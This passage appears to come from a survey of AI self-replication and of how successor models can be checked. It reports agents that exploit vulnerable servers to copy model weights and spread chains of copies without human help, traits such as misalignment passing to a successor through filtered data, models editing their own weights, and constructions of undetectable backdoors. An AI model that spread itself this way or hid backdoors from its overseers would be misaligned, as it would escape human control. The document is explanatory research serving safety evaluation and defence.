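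Work by Dohmatob and colleagues seems to contradict this reply, but its standard for avoiding collapse is stricter. According to Zhang and colleagues, it shows that even a tiny share of generated data can cause collapse, meaning that the model stops improving as the training set grows. The model's error can stop falling in this way and still stay below a fixed limit, as in the reply. Keeping the original data prevents runaway decline, but it doesn't guarantee that a successor will be as good as its parent. It also works only if someone has stored those data where the system cannot lose or overwrite them.

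### Subliminal learning

Output can also transmit traits that no reader would find in it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model a prompt stating that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

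A harmful trait can spread in the same way. The researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. A second model, trained only on filtered numbers from the first, gave such answers nearly 10% of the time. The original model, before fine-tuning, never did, and models trained on numbers from harmless models did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models started with different weights. A network with two weights shows how a shared start helps. Let its output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the teacher and the student both start with weights (1, 1).

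1. Further training changes the teacher's weights to (3, 2).
2. On the input (1, 1), the teacher now outputs 5 and the student outputs 2.
3. One small training step towards the teacher's answer raises both of the student's weights by, say, 0.3, to (1.3, 1.3).
4. On the input (1, 0), which was not in the training data, the student's output rises from 1 to 1.3. The teacher's output there is 3, so the student has moved closer to it.

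Cloud and colleagues prove more generally that if both networks start from the same weights, a small enough step of this kind never moves the student in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, whatever the inputs. The argument fails for large networks that start from different weights, because the weight in a given position may have an entirely different role in each.

Subliminal learning matters for AI systems that train their own successors because parent and successor often share their starting weights. Reading or filtering the training text cannot rule out that an unwanted trait has passed on, so someone has to test the successor itself.

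### Networks that output their own weights

Some researchers have tried to build a neural network that outputs its own weights, as a quine outputs its own source code. A network cannot have one output for each of its weights, because each additional output needs at least one more weight. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021) explains that neural network quines get around this with an indirect encoding. For example, the network can take the position of one weight as input and return that weight's value, and software repeats the query for every position.

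A network whose weights are all 0 always outputs 0, so it reproduces itself perfectly but trivially, like the empty Python file. In *Neural Network Quine*, Chang and Lipson (2018) trained networks whose weights were not all 0, but these networks reproduced themselves only approximately. They also trained one network both to reproduce its weights and to recognise handwritten digits. It classified about 90% of the digits correctly, compared with about 96% for the same network trained on digits alone.

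The two tasks compete for the same weights. The network also depends on outside software to train it and to load its predicted weights into a second network, and Schmidgall doubts for this reason that such networks truly replicate themselves. His own programs reproduce source code instead:

1. A program reads its own source code into memory and creates a small neural network with random weights.
2. It trains the network to write out that source code one character at a time, using the network's previous output as input.
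3. When the network's text matches the stored code, the program saves the text as a new file and runs it.
4. The new program starts again with a fresh network.

The comparison in step 3 ensures that the text is copied exactly. The trained weights do not pass to the next generation, so each network reaches the same behaviour with different weights.

Reproducing through a trained network is slower than using a copy command, which could duplicate the file at once. In an experiment where programs varied their training settings at random and competed for 16 places, the average time to reproduce fell from 175 seconds for the first programs to 41 seconds after 500 programs. Schmidgall suggests that such programs could also repair themselves, because the network holds a second version of the code. But damage to the weights would corrupt that version, and something intact still has to start the repair.

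### Palisade Research's replication tests

AI agents can reproduce much more easily than neural quines, because they can use a computer's ordinary copying tools. In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether agents could break into another computer on a test network and start a working copy of a model there. In earlier work, Pan and colleagues gave a model direct access to the second computer, and 70% of attempts succeeded.

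Qwen's weights are public, so the Qwen agents could copy their own weights along with their controlling code. Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own weights. The researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to install instead.

| Model running the agent | Weights it installed | Refused runs | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
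| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 1 of 26 | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
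| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Counting those runs as failures lowers the rate from 19% to 7% for Qwen3.5-122B and from 33% to 15% for GPT-5.4.

The most widely reported figure, 81%, is the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 produced agents that ran on a different model, Qwen3.5-122B. If the unit being copied includes the weights, this is not self-replication. Qwen3.5-122B itself succeeded in only 19% of comparable runs, so a line of copies that began with Claude would continue with a less capable model or, in von Neumann's terms, a simpler machine.

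Some agents downloaded the published Qwen weights from the internet instead of copying the file on their own machine. Air and colleagues had not suggested this to the agents, and saw it most often with Opus 4.6. The result is the same as long as the public file matches the local one, but the successor then depends on whoever maintains the public file.

A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests, which does not establish that the copy behaved like its parent. As a stricter test, the researchers started new runs from copies of Qwen3.5-122B that earlier agents had set up. The success rate was 9% in the second generation and 6% in the third, again without refusals. Each generation had to enter a different kind of target, so the fall from 19% does not show that copies lose ability.

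The refusals varied even more than the success rates. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of runs in the first generation, none in the second and 78% in the third. The target and the wording of the prompt varied between runs, and a weight file alone does not determine whether an agent will refuse.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a computer in Canada. The agent and its successors copied their weights, controlling code and prompt to computers in the United States, Finland and India in turn, without human help. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

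### Objections to the Palisade results

The targets were easy to attack because each had one deliberate weakness and no defences such as intrusion detection, and the prompt named the machine to attack. Each target also needed a suitable graphics chip and enough disk space, about 119 gigabytes for the largest Qwen model. Air and colleagues expect that finding vulnerable machines of this kind would be the main difficulty on the real internet, but they did not test how hard it would be.

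Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, told *The Guardian* that the test environments were like "soft jelly", Futurism reports. He argued that moving 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would attract attention, and that ordinary malware has copied itself for decades. He still thought this was probably the first time an AI model had shown it could copy itself by exploiting weaknesses in a new server. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine on networks used for AI work, so defenders may not notice a model being copied.

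The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes a simulator that Palisade built from its measurements. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets and successors as capable as Opus. It projects 13,000 copies of Opus after twelve hours, which the researchers call an upper limit. Successors that capable would require Opus's own weights, and no agent in the tests had access to them.

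### Copies split across machines

In October 2026 Anthropic reported tests of smaller replicators, where the unit is even harder to define. One model with 26 billion weights ran across 15 Android TV boxes, according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026). No single box ran the whole model. Bonifacic (2026), in *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, cites Michael Bailey's objection that "self-replication" is not quite the right term for a model split this way.

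Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură* reports that in another of Anthropic's experiments, one model spread a different model to all eight available machines on a virtual network in four out of five tests. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the research technically interesting but did not think that running a model on cheap TV boxes was a major threat in itself. Anthropic has not shown that the whole process works reliably outside a controlled test.

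Successors can also inherit information outside their weights, such as written notes. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* describes a test in which instances of the model Qwen3.5-9B read notes left by earlier instances. By the fifth generation, their success rate had risen from 45% to 84%. The improvement came from the notes, so a check that compared only the weights would have missed it. Notes could just as easily pass on a mistake or a harmful instruction.

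### What language models know about their own workings

A program that can obtain its own code can examine it before changing it. It is less clear whether a language model has comparable access to itself. Models often describe how they reached an answer, but they may have learned such descriptions from human writing. Song and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues review, propose a stricter standard for introspection, which requires a model to learn about its internal states by a method that is more reliable, or takes less computation, than observing the model from outside.

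Some studies suggest that models meet this standard in narrow cases. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, even though the second had learned from examples of that behaviour. Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way, such as taking risks, could accurately describe this tendency.

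Other studies found no such advantage. Song and colleagues asked 21 models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched a similar model's. Models could also estimate the temperature setting, which controls how random their word choices are, but they estimated their own no better than they estimated other models'.

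Experiments that change a model's internal activity can test whether its reports about that activity reflect real access to it or are just plausible stories. Lindsey, of Anthropic, inserted the pattern for a particular concept into a model's activity and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Even with the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. Li and colleagues found that models could monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

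Current models probably have some access to their own states, because the positive results are hard to explain away completely. But this access is unreliable and concerns temporary activity and general tendencies. None of these studies shows a model recalling its own weights. An operator cannot rely on a model's description of itself to determine what a successor has inherited.

### Can a language model have a complete self-description?

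Zhang and colleagues argue that current language models lack the complete self-description that their theory requires for sustained self-improvement. An agent may be able to rewrite its controlling code, but its self-description is incomplete unless it also covers the model. For a model on its own, they claim that the self-description can only be approximate, because the model's weights are numbers rather than symbols, and that errors would grow as the model repeatedly described and changed itself. The weights would also far exceed the amount of text a model can process at once.

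Numerical weights can be copied as exactly as source code, because a computer stores each weight as a finite string of bits. Errors arise when a network has to predict its own weights, as in a neural quine, but not when an agent copies the file that stores them. The file's size isn't a decisive obstacle either, because an agent can use a program to read and edit it one part at a time.

An agent that opens its own weight file gets a complete description of itself from its surroundings, like the one-line Python program that reads its own source file. Zhang and colleagues call a system self-contained only if it generates this description itself, and no language model is known to do this with its weights. Their conclusion is correct under this definition, but it does not show that an agent with access to its weight file cannot improve itself.

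In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3.5-27B a copy of its own weights, a Python session for editing them, and practice maths problems. They blocked all ordinary training methods. The model could run the edited copy up to 20 times and then submit or withdraw its edit.

One tool reduces what a layer of the network contributes in a chosen direction. If W is the layer's table of weights, u is a direction of length 1 and α is a fraction, the edited table is

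W − αuuᵀW.

With direction (1, 0) and α = 0.5, a layer output of (3, 4) becomes (1.5, 4). The model had to choose a direction linked to a fault in its answers, such as repeating a sentence until it ran out of space.

In eight sessions that included a separate check on reserved problems, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new problems. Another gained 4.0 points, and the third gained 0.5, which could be chance. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) notes that each session started from the original weights, so these gains are not cumulative. The article also found no independent replication.

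In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), each accepted edit becomes part of the model that writes the next one, and a hidden test determines which edits are accepted. This process resembles a line of successors and carries the same risk that accepted changes may do harm the test does not measure.

The smaller models that Fan and colleagues tested had access to their weights but did not improve themselves. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit. The one with 4 billion withdrew edits that had left it unable to solve any test problem, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to 0%.

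Fan and colleagues also tested repair. They replaced eight rows of weights in one layer of a copy with random numbers about 200 times larger than usual. The damaged copy solved none of 200 maths problems. The undamaged model, which has 27 billion weights, then examined the copy and wrote new values without seeing the original ones. The repaired copy solved 33% of the problems and reached 83% of the original accuracy on six sets of image tasks not used in the repair.

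Numbers that large are easy to spot, so the test does not show that a model could find subtler damage. The repairer was also intact, and making the damaged copy diagnose itself would have been a harder test. The repair restored much of the behaviour but not the original weights, so the repaired copy is a new program and would fail a fingerprint check.

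## Checking a trained network that cannot be read as code

A fingerprint can confirm that a network's weights have not changed. But rounding, fine-tuning and repair all change them, and someone then has to find out what the new network does without being able to read it like source code.

### Fixed networks and open-ended agents

A network with fixed weights performs a fixed number of steps on an input of a given size, so it always halts. If the network has finitely many possible inputs, a program that always halts can check its outputs by running it on every input. Rice's theorem does not apply, because networks of a fixed size are not a general-purpose language.

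Checking every possible input would take too long. An image of 784 pixels (28 by 28), each black or white, has 2^784, or about 10^236, possible versions. A computer that had checked a billion billion images every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36 of them.

Undecidability can return when a network is part of an agent, because the agent's controlling code runs the network repeatedly and lets it store notes and run programs. Suppose an agent reliably follows the instruction "run program e on input x, then delete the file". Given unlimited time and memory, it deletes the file exactly when e halts on x. No program that always halts can correctly predict whether the agent will delete the file for every e and x, even though each run of the network finishes.

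A limit on the number of steps makes the question decidable again, though trying every case would usually take far too much computation. Examining the controlling code sometimes answers the question with less. If that code blocks every command that could delete the file, the file is safe whatever the network outputs.

### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification proves that a network meets a specification on every input in some region, without running it on each one. For an image classifier, the specification is often local robustness, which means that the label stays the same when each pixel changes by no more than a small amount.

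Many networks are built from a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Here is a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. A verifier can prove this as follows:

1. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1.
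2. Their sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2, which is not enough.
3. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y equals h₁, which is at most 1.
4. If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₁ is 0 and y equals h₂, which is at most 1.

The first bound was too loose because it allowed h₁ and h₂ to be 1 at the same time. Splitting the problem into cases fixed this, but each ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 ReLUs could produce about 10^90 cases. Verifiers therefore calculate rough bounds first and split only where those bounds are too loose.

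No known method avoids this growth for every network. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding whether some permitted input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete, so a method that always did this quickly would also solve a large family of hard problems quickly. The result holds even for networks with one layer, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends it to networks that use only ReLU.

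One of those hard problems, 3-SAT, shows why. It asks whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition in a list, where a condition looks like "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. A network with one such unit per condition can count the failures.

The inputs must also be exactly 0 or 1. For each input x, the network can calculate x − 2·ReLU(x − ½), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, and add the results in a second output. Both outputs can be 0 at the same time exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether this is possible could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

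### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Trained networks may be much easier to verify than networks built to encode puzzles. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report how 13 verification tools performed on a shared set of problems, each consisting of a network, a property to check and a time limit. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

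That 94% success rate depends heavily on the choice of problems. Almost a third of them came from a single benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 weights. These networks classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that takes this list as input. A reworded sentence could therefore still produce numbers outside the verified region.

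Other problems involved networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions (13,000 weights and 5 inputs) and image classifiers with a few million weights. The largest network entered had 138 million weights, but the overall success rate does not show how many of that network's properties any tool could prove.

Image classifiers can be hard to verify even when researchers train them to be verifiable. In a test on six such networks, the verification tool α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties. It ran out of time on 5% of them overall and on 14% for the hardest network. That network labelled 85.4% of its test images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 60.3% that the label was correct and would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255.

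The gap is much larger for language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the main verification methods still apply only to small networks, although it predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of weights. Even then, someone would have to write the specification, and nobody knows how to express "the advice is harmless" as an inequality, the way one can express "the label does not change".

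The competition's new format for specifications may be particularly helpful for checking successors, because it can describe properties that involve several networks. An operator could use it to ask whether a successor's output always stays within a given distance of its parent's. The operator would not need to define a good output, but the successor would inherit any fault in the parent.

### How far to trust a verifier

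A verifier is a large program and may contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 answers from the tool NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. When tools disagreed, the organisers ran the network on the proposed counterexample to check whether it broke the rule. But if every tool misses a counterexample, a false claim of proof can go unnoticed. Some benchmarks therefore contain problems with known answers, including 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles, or counterexamples that the designers hid.

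Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used an AI coding agent to build the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. It settled 3,108 problems with no recorded error. Few people would want to approve a self-modifying system on that record alone, especially if a similar AI model had written both the system and its verifier. The organisers eventually want tools to supply a proof with each positive verdict, so that a much smaller program could check the proof.

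Rounding can also invalidate a verifier's result. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the chip that runs the network rounds its results. A network whose output is very close to the permitted limit may therefore pass the check and still break the rule when it runs. A verifier can allow for rounding errors, as PyRAT does on ordinary processors, or the operator can require a margin between the output and the limit that is larger than any such error.

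How a network is written also affects whether a tool can verify it. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. A successor could therefore behave exactly like its parent and still fail to get a certificate within the time limit.

### When an old certificate still applies

A proof about one set of weights does not automatically cover another, however similar. Whether the proof can be reused depends on how much change in the weights it allows for.

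In the tiny network above, y is at most 1 and the specification allows 1.5, which leaves a margin of 0.5. Suppose fine-tuning changes each of the four weights on x₁ and x₂ by at most 0.1. Because the inputs are at most 1, each difference inside a ReLU changes by at most 0.2. The two ReLU outputs together change by at most 0.4, so y is at most 1.4 and the old certificate still applies.

If the weights change by up to 0.2, the same calculation allows y to reach 1.8, so the old certificate no longer proves the property. A new proof that treats the cases separately shows that y cannot exceed 1.2, so the property still holds. Losing a certificate is therefore not evidence that the network has become unsafe. The verifier may save time by starting from the old list of cases, but it has to prove each one again.

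This simple calculation soon becomes useless as networks get deeper, because later layers can magnify an early change. If each layer can at most double a difference, a change of 0.001 after the first layer could grow to more than 500,000 after 29 more layers. The real effect is usually far smaller, but the calculation cannot rule out the extreme case.

A verifier can instead prove a property for a whole range of weights at once. Ladner and colleagues mention that the latest version of the tool NNV can analyse changes to weights as well as inputs. If such a proof covers every weight within 0.01 of its present value, an operator can approve a successor by checking that no weight has changed by more than that. The operator must always compare the successor with the weights in the original proof, because a hundred successive changes of 0.01 can add up to 1, even if each is acceptable when compared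 with the version before it.

A certificate also carries over if the successor provably computes the same function, and it remains valid for any part of a system that does not change. One suggestion from the work on safeNLP is to use small verified networks as filters for larger ones. An operator could then retrain the large model without losing the filter's certificate, although that certificate would cover only what the filter does.

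### What 3,000 successful tests establish

When a proof is out of reach, the operator can test the network on randomly chosen inputs. Suppose it passes 3,000 tests in a row. If it failed on 0.1% of inputs, the probability of this would be

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05.

If a network passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the operator can put its failure rate below about 0.1%, using a method that gives a wrong limit at most 5% of the time. A network with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time, and one with a higher rate would do so even less often. In general, n tests without a failure give a limit of about 3/n, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million tests.

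The number of weights does not appear in this calculation, so it works for the largest language models. It does require three things:

- The test inputs must be independent and come from the same source as the inputs in real use.
- Someone must be able to tell whether each output is correct.
- The network must not change during or after the tests.

At a million requests a day, a failure limit of 0.1% also allows 1,000 failures, and they could all occur on the same kind of request.

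A successor needs new tests, but the operator may not have to judge every answer again. If the parent and successor are both deterministic, the operator can run them on the same 3,000 random inputs. If their answers all match, the operator can be 95% confident that the two disagree on fewer than about 0.1% of inputs. If the parent's failure rate is also below 0.1% with 95% confidence, the successor's is below 0.2% with at least 90% confidence, because the two 5% chances of error add up to at most 10%.

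Random tests give little protection against an attacker who chooses the inputs. The attacker needs only one input that triggers a failure, and that input may be so rare that random tests never include it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company secretly adds a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key control the decision. A customer with the key can get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits. The network is still as accurate on ordinary applications as the bank expected.

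They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell the altered network from one that an honest company would have produced with the same training method. A procedure is efficient if its running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem. An exhaustive search could find the backdoor, but it would take far too long. The definition has a black-box version, in which the bank can only run the network on inputs of its choice, and a white-box version, in which it can also examine every weight.

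The black-box construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature is a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check with a matching public key. The company builds the check into the network:

1. The altered network treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature.
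2. If the signature is not valid, the network gives its normal answer.
3. If the signature is valid, the network gives the answer the company wants.

Random tests will almost never contain a valid signature. The bank cannot construct one either, unless it can break the signature scheme. Secure schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but no one has proved it.

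Someone who examined the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures. They still could not find an input that triggers it, and seeing other people's triggers would not help them make a new one.

The white-box construction hides the backdoor in random numbers. It applies to a training method called Random Fourier Features, which fills the first layer with random weights, passes the results through a cosine function, and trains only the last layer. The company follows this method except that it draws the random weights from a slightly different source. These weights have a hidden pattern, so adding the secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of every cosine, and therefore the decision.

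The bank would have to recognise that the weights were not truly random. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient way of doing this would solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers consider those problems hard enough to base new encryption systems on them. But anyone who sees one application before and after the change can obtain the backdoor's key by subtracting one version from the other.

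### Which networks the result covers

The white-box proof covers Random Fourier Features and a similar method for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Both methods leave the first layer's random weights unchanged. Developers of large language models train all the layers, and the proof does not show that the hidden pattern would survive that training. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result as a proof of concept.

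The theorem shows that an untrusted trainer who uses one of these methods can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection will reveal. A bank that finds nothing suspicious in a network trained this way has therefore learned very little about whether it has this kind of backdoor. The theorem does not show that any particular network has a backdoor, or that every backdoor is undetectable.

Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Ordinary training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that a small change to any single weight has no effect. Training then leaves every weight as it was. A bank that fine-tuned the whole network would notice that nothing changed, but the company could protect only the signature checker and leave the rest trainable. Most natural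 versions of the checker resist training even without being rebuilt.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its parts do. This is easy in the tiny network above. One ReLU responds when x₁ is larger, the other when x₂ is larger, and the output is the distance between the inputs. In a language model, a researcher may look for a pattern of activity that accompanies a concept, then strengthen or remove the pattern to see whether the output changes as expected. The introspection tests on Claude Opus 4.1 used such patterns.

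Successful experiments of this kind are good evidence that a network contains a particular mechanism. Showing that it contains no harmful mechanism is much harder, because the researcher would have to account for everything else the network does. Nobody has done this for a large language model. For some networks, the white-box theorem rules out any efficient inspection that would always reveal a backdoor.

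Backdoors that an attacker installs through training data are easier to study. The attacker adds examples that pair texts meeting a secret condition with a harmful answer, and the network learns the condition from them. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender can recover the condition if the attacker conveyed it only through the labels on the examples.

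Suppose the attacker trained a network on 1,000 texts, each labelled as a trigger or harmless. A defender with another 1,000 labelled texts of the same kind can run the same training procedure and get a second network that responds to nearly the same triggers. A trigger condition too hard for the defender's network to learn would also be too hard for the attacker's.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text, and both did no better than chance when it was a cryptographically hard rule. However, the defender needs enough known triggers to start with and may have none. Recovering the condition is also different from detecting or removing a backdoor. The proof does not cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights or hides in the random numbers, as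 Goldwasser and colleagues did.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces methods that can remove a backdoor without detecting it. The paper compares this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The methods build on the same idea as self-correcting programs, which work out one answer from a program's answers to random inputs.

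Suppose an honest loan decision depends on only three of 50 yes-or-no facts, and all combinations of facts are equally common. "Approve" counts as 1 and "reject" as −1, and each fact is also 1 or −1. Any rule based on three facts is a weighted sum of eight patterns, such as "fact 1" or "fact 1 times fact 3". Each weight is the average, over all combinations of facts, of the decision times the pattern, and is always a multiple of 1/4.

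If a backdoor changes the network's decision on one application in a million, it can shift each average by at most two millionths. A defender can estimate the averages by running the network on chosen applications, keep only the patterns with large averages, and build a new classifier from those patterns. The new classifier is the same with or without the backdoor, so the attacker's key no longer works.

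The defender does not need to examine the weights or trust the company, but the guarantee depends on the correct decisions having a simple structure. Goldwasser and colleagues also give methods for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial. These methods can correct one answer at a time, which takes less work than building a new classifier.

A more common defence, called randomised smoothing, runs the network on many slightly altered versions of an input and combines the answers. It fails if the attacker has corrupted all the inputs near the target. The methods of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by using inputs that each look like an ordinary random input. To affect these methods, an attacker would have to corrupt a large share of all inputs, and the bank would notice the loss of accuracy.

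They also show that no method of this kind can work for every possible source of data. They consider their results preliminary evidence that the approach could help with real networks. Nobody has shown that the correct answers to the questions people ask a general-purpose assistant have a simple enough structure for this approach to work.

### Thompson's compiler

Software had a similar problem long before neural networks were common. The hidden flaw in Thompson's compiler survives even when someone rebuilds the compiler from clean source code. An attacker can create such a compiler in three steps:

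1. Change the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Change the source again so that, whenever the compiler compiles its own source, it adds both of these changes to the result.
3. Compile the altered source once, install the resulting machine code, and put the original source back.

The source is now clean, but the installed compiler is still infected and produces another infected compiler when it compiles that source. The hidden code can keep reproducing because, like a quine, it includes the information needed to copy itself.

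*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) presents a test for this attack that uses a second compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler. Compiling A's source code with A should reproduce A.

1. Compile A's source with the second compiler, and call the result X. X will probably differ from A, because the two compilers translate programs differently. But it should behave as A's source specifies.
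2. Compile A's source again, this time with X, and call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A has no hidden code, A and X implement the same source code, so they should produce identical machine code from the same input. Y then matches A exactly. If A contains Thompson's hidden code and the second compiler does not add it, Y will lack that code and will not match A.

The test requires compilers that always produce the same output from the same input. The second compiler can be slow or have unrelated faults, as long as it translates A's source correctly and does not contain the same attack. A match shows that compiler A corresponds to its source, but people still have to check the source. A proof like CakeML's also shows that the compiler translates programs correctly.

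### A second compiler for networks

Training turns code and data into weights, much as compiling turns source code into machine code. An operator could therefore ask an independent company to repeat the training on other hardware, then compare the two sets of weights.

Both companies would have to do the arithmetic in exactly the same way, because small differences in rounding would normally make the weights differ. Retraining a large model would also be very expensive. Randomness is a harder problem, because two honest companies get different weights if they use different random numbers, but if the second company reuses the first company's numbers, it also reproduces any backdoor hidden in them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them together, provided at least one server is honest.

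The training data are also much harder to inspect than a compiler's source. Subliminal learning shows that harmless-looking text can pass on a trait from the model that wrote it, so a model that writes its successor's training data could act like Thompson's compiler. The risk should be lower if the model writing the data has different starting weights from the successor, since the effect mostly disappeared under that condition. Such a model would play a role like that of Wheeler's second compiler. But successors trained on the two models' data would differ even if both models were harmless, so a bit-by-bit comparison could not show whether a trait had been passed on.

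Some methods check part of this chain. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the trainer records the weights at many points during training, and a verifier repeats a random selection of the steps between them. If 1% of the steps are false, a check of 300 steps has about a 5% chance of missing all the false ones. If only one step in 10,000 is false, that chance rises to 97%.

A system called *Sable* (2026) produces a proof that a language model with particular weights generated a given text. The verifier first compares a fingerprint of the weights with the one it expects, and rejects the proof if they differ. An operator who has tested a model can use these proofs to confirm that a remote computer is still running it. The proof does not show that the text is correct or that the model is free of backdoors.

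### Outputs that carry their own proof

A program can sometimes check an answer without any knowledge of the network that produced it. Suppose a network outputs 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, along with the equation 212 − 159 = 53. A short program can confirm that 53 divides both numbers and that the subtraction is right. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

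*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes self-proving networks. Such a network gives an answer, then proves it correct by replying to questions from a verifier, a simple program written by people. The verifier must be sound, which means that for every input it rejects a wrong answer with high probability, whatever network produced it. In one experiment, Amit and colleagues trained a network to compute greatest common divisors and prove its results.

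The network's success rate is only an average over typical inputs. If the verifier accepts the network's answer on 90% of them and accepts a wrong answer at most 1% of the time, the network is correct on at least 89%. On a particular input, it may still give a wrong answer or fail to prove a correct one, and the user then has to ask again or use another method.

The soundness guarantee holds after any change to the weights. If fine-tuning ruins the network, the verifier will reject more answers, but it will not become more likely to accept a wrong one. The same is true of a backdoor, because a secret key does not help the network prove a false statement. The operator has to protect only the verifier, as with a proof gate.

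The method requires a precise definition of a correct answer and a practical way to prove that an answer meets it. Formal mathematical proofs satisfy both conditions. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), so does code that has to produce a required output, but learning from experience does not, because no derivation from axioms can settle whether a prediction is right.

A verifier also checks only what it receives. An agent could delete a file while sending a valid proof about 212 and 159, so an operator who relies on proofs must still limit the agent's other actions.
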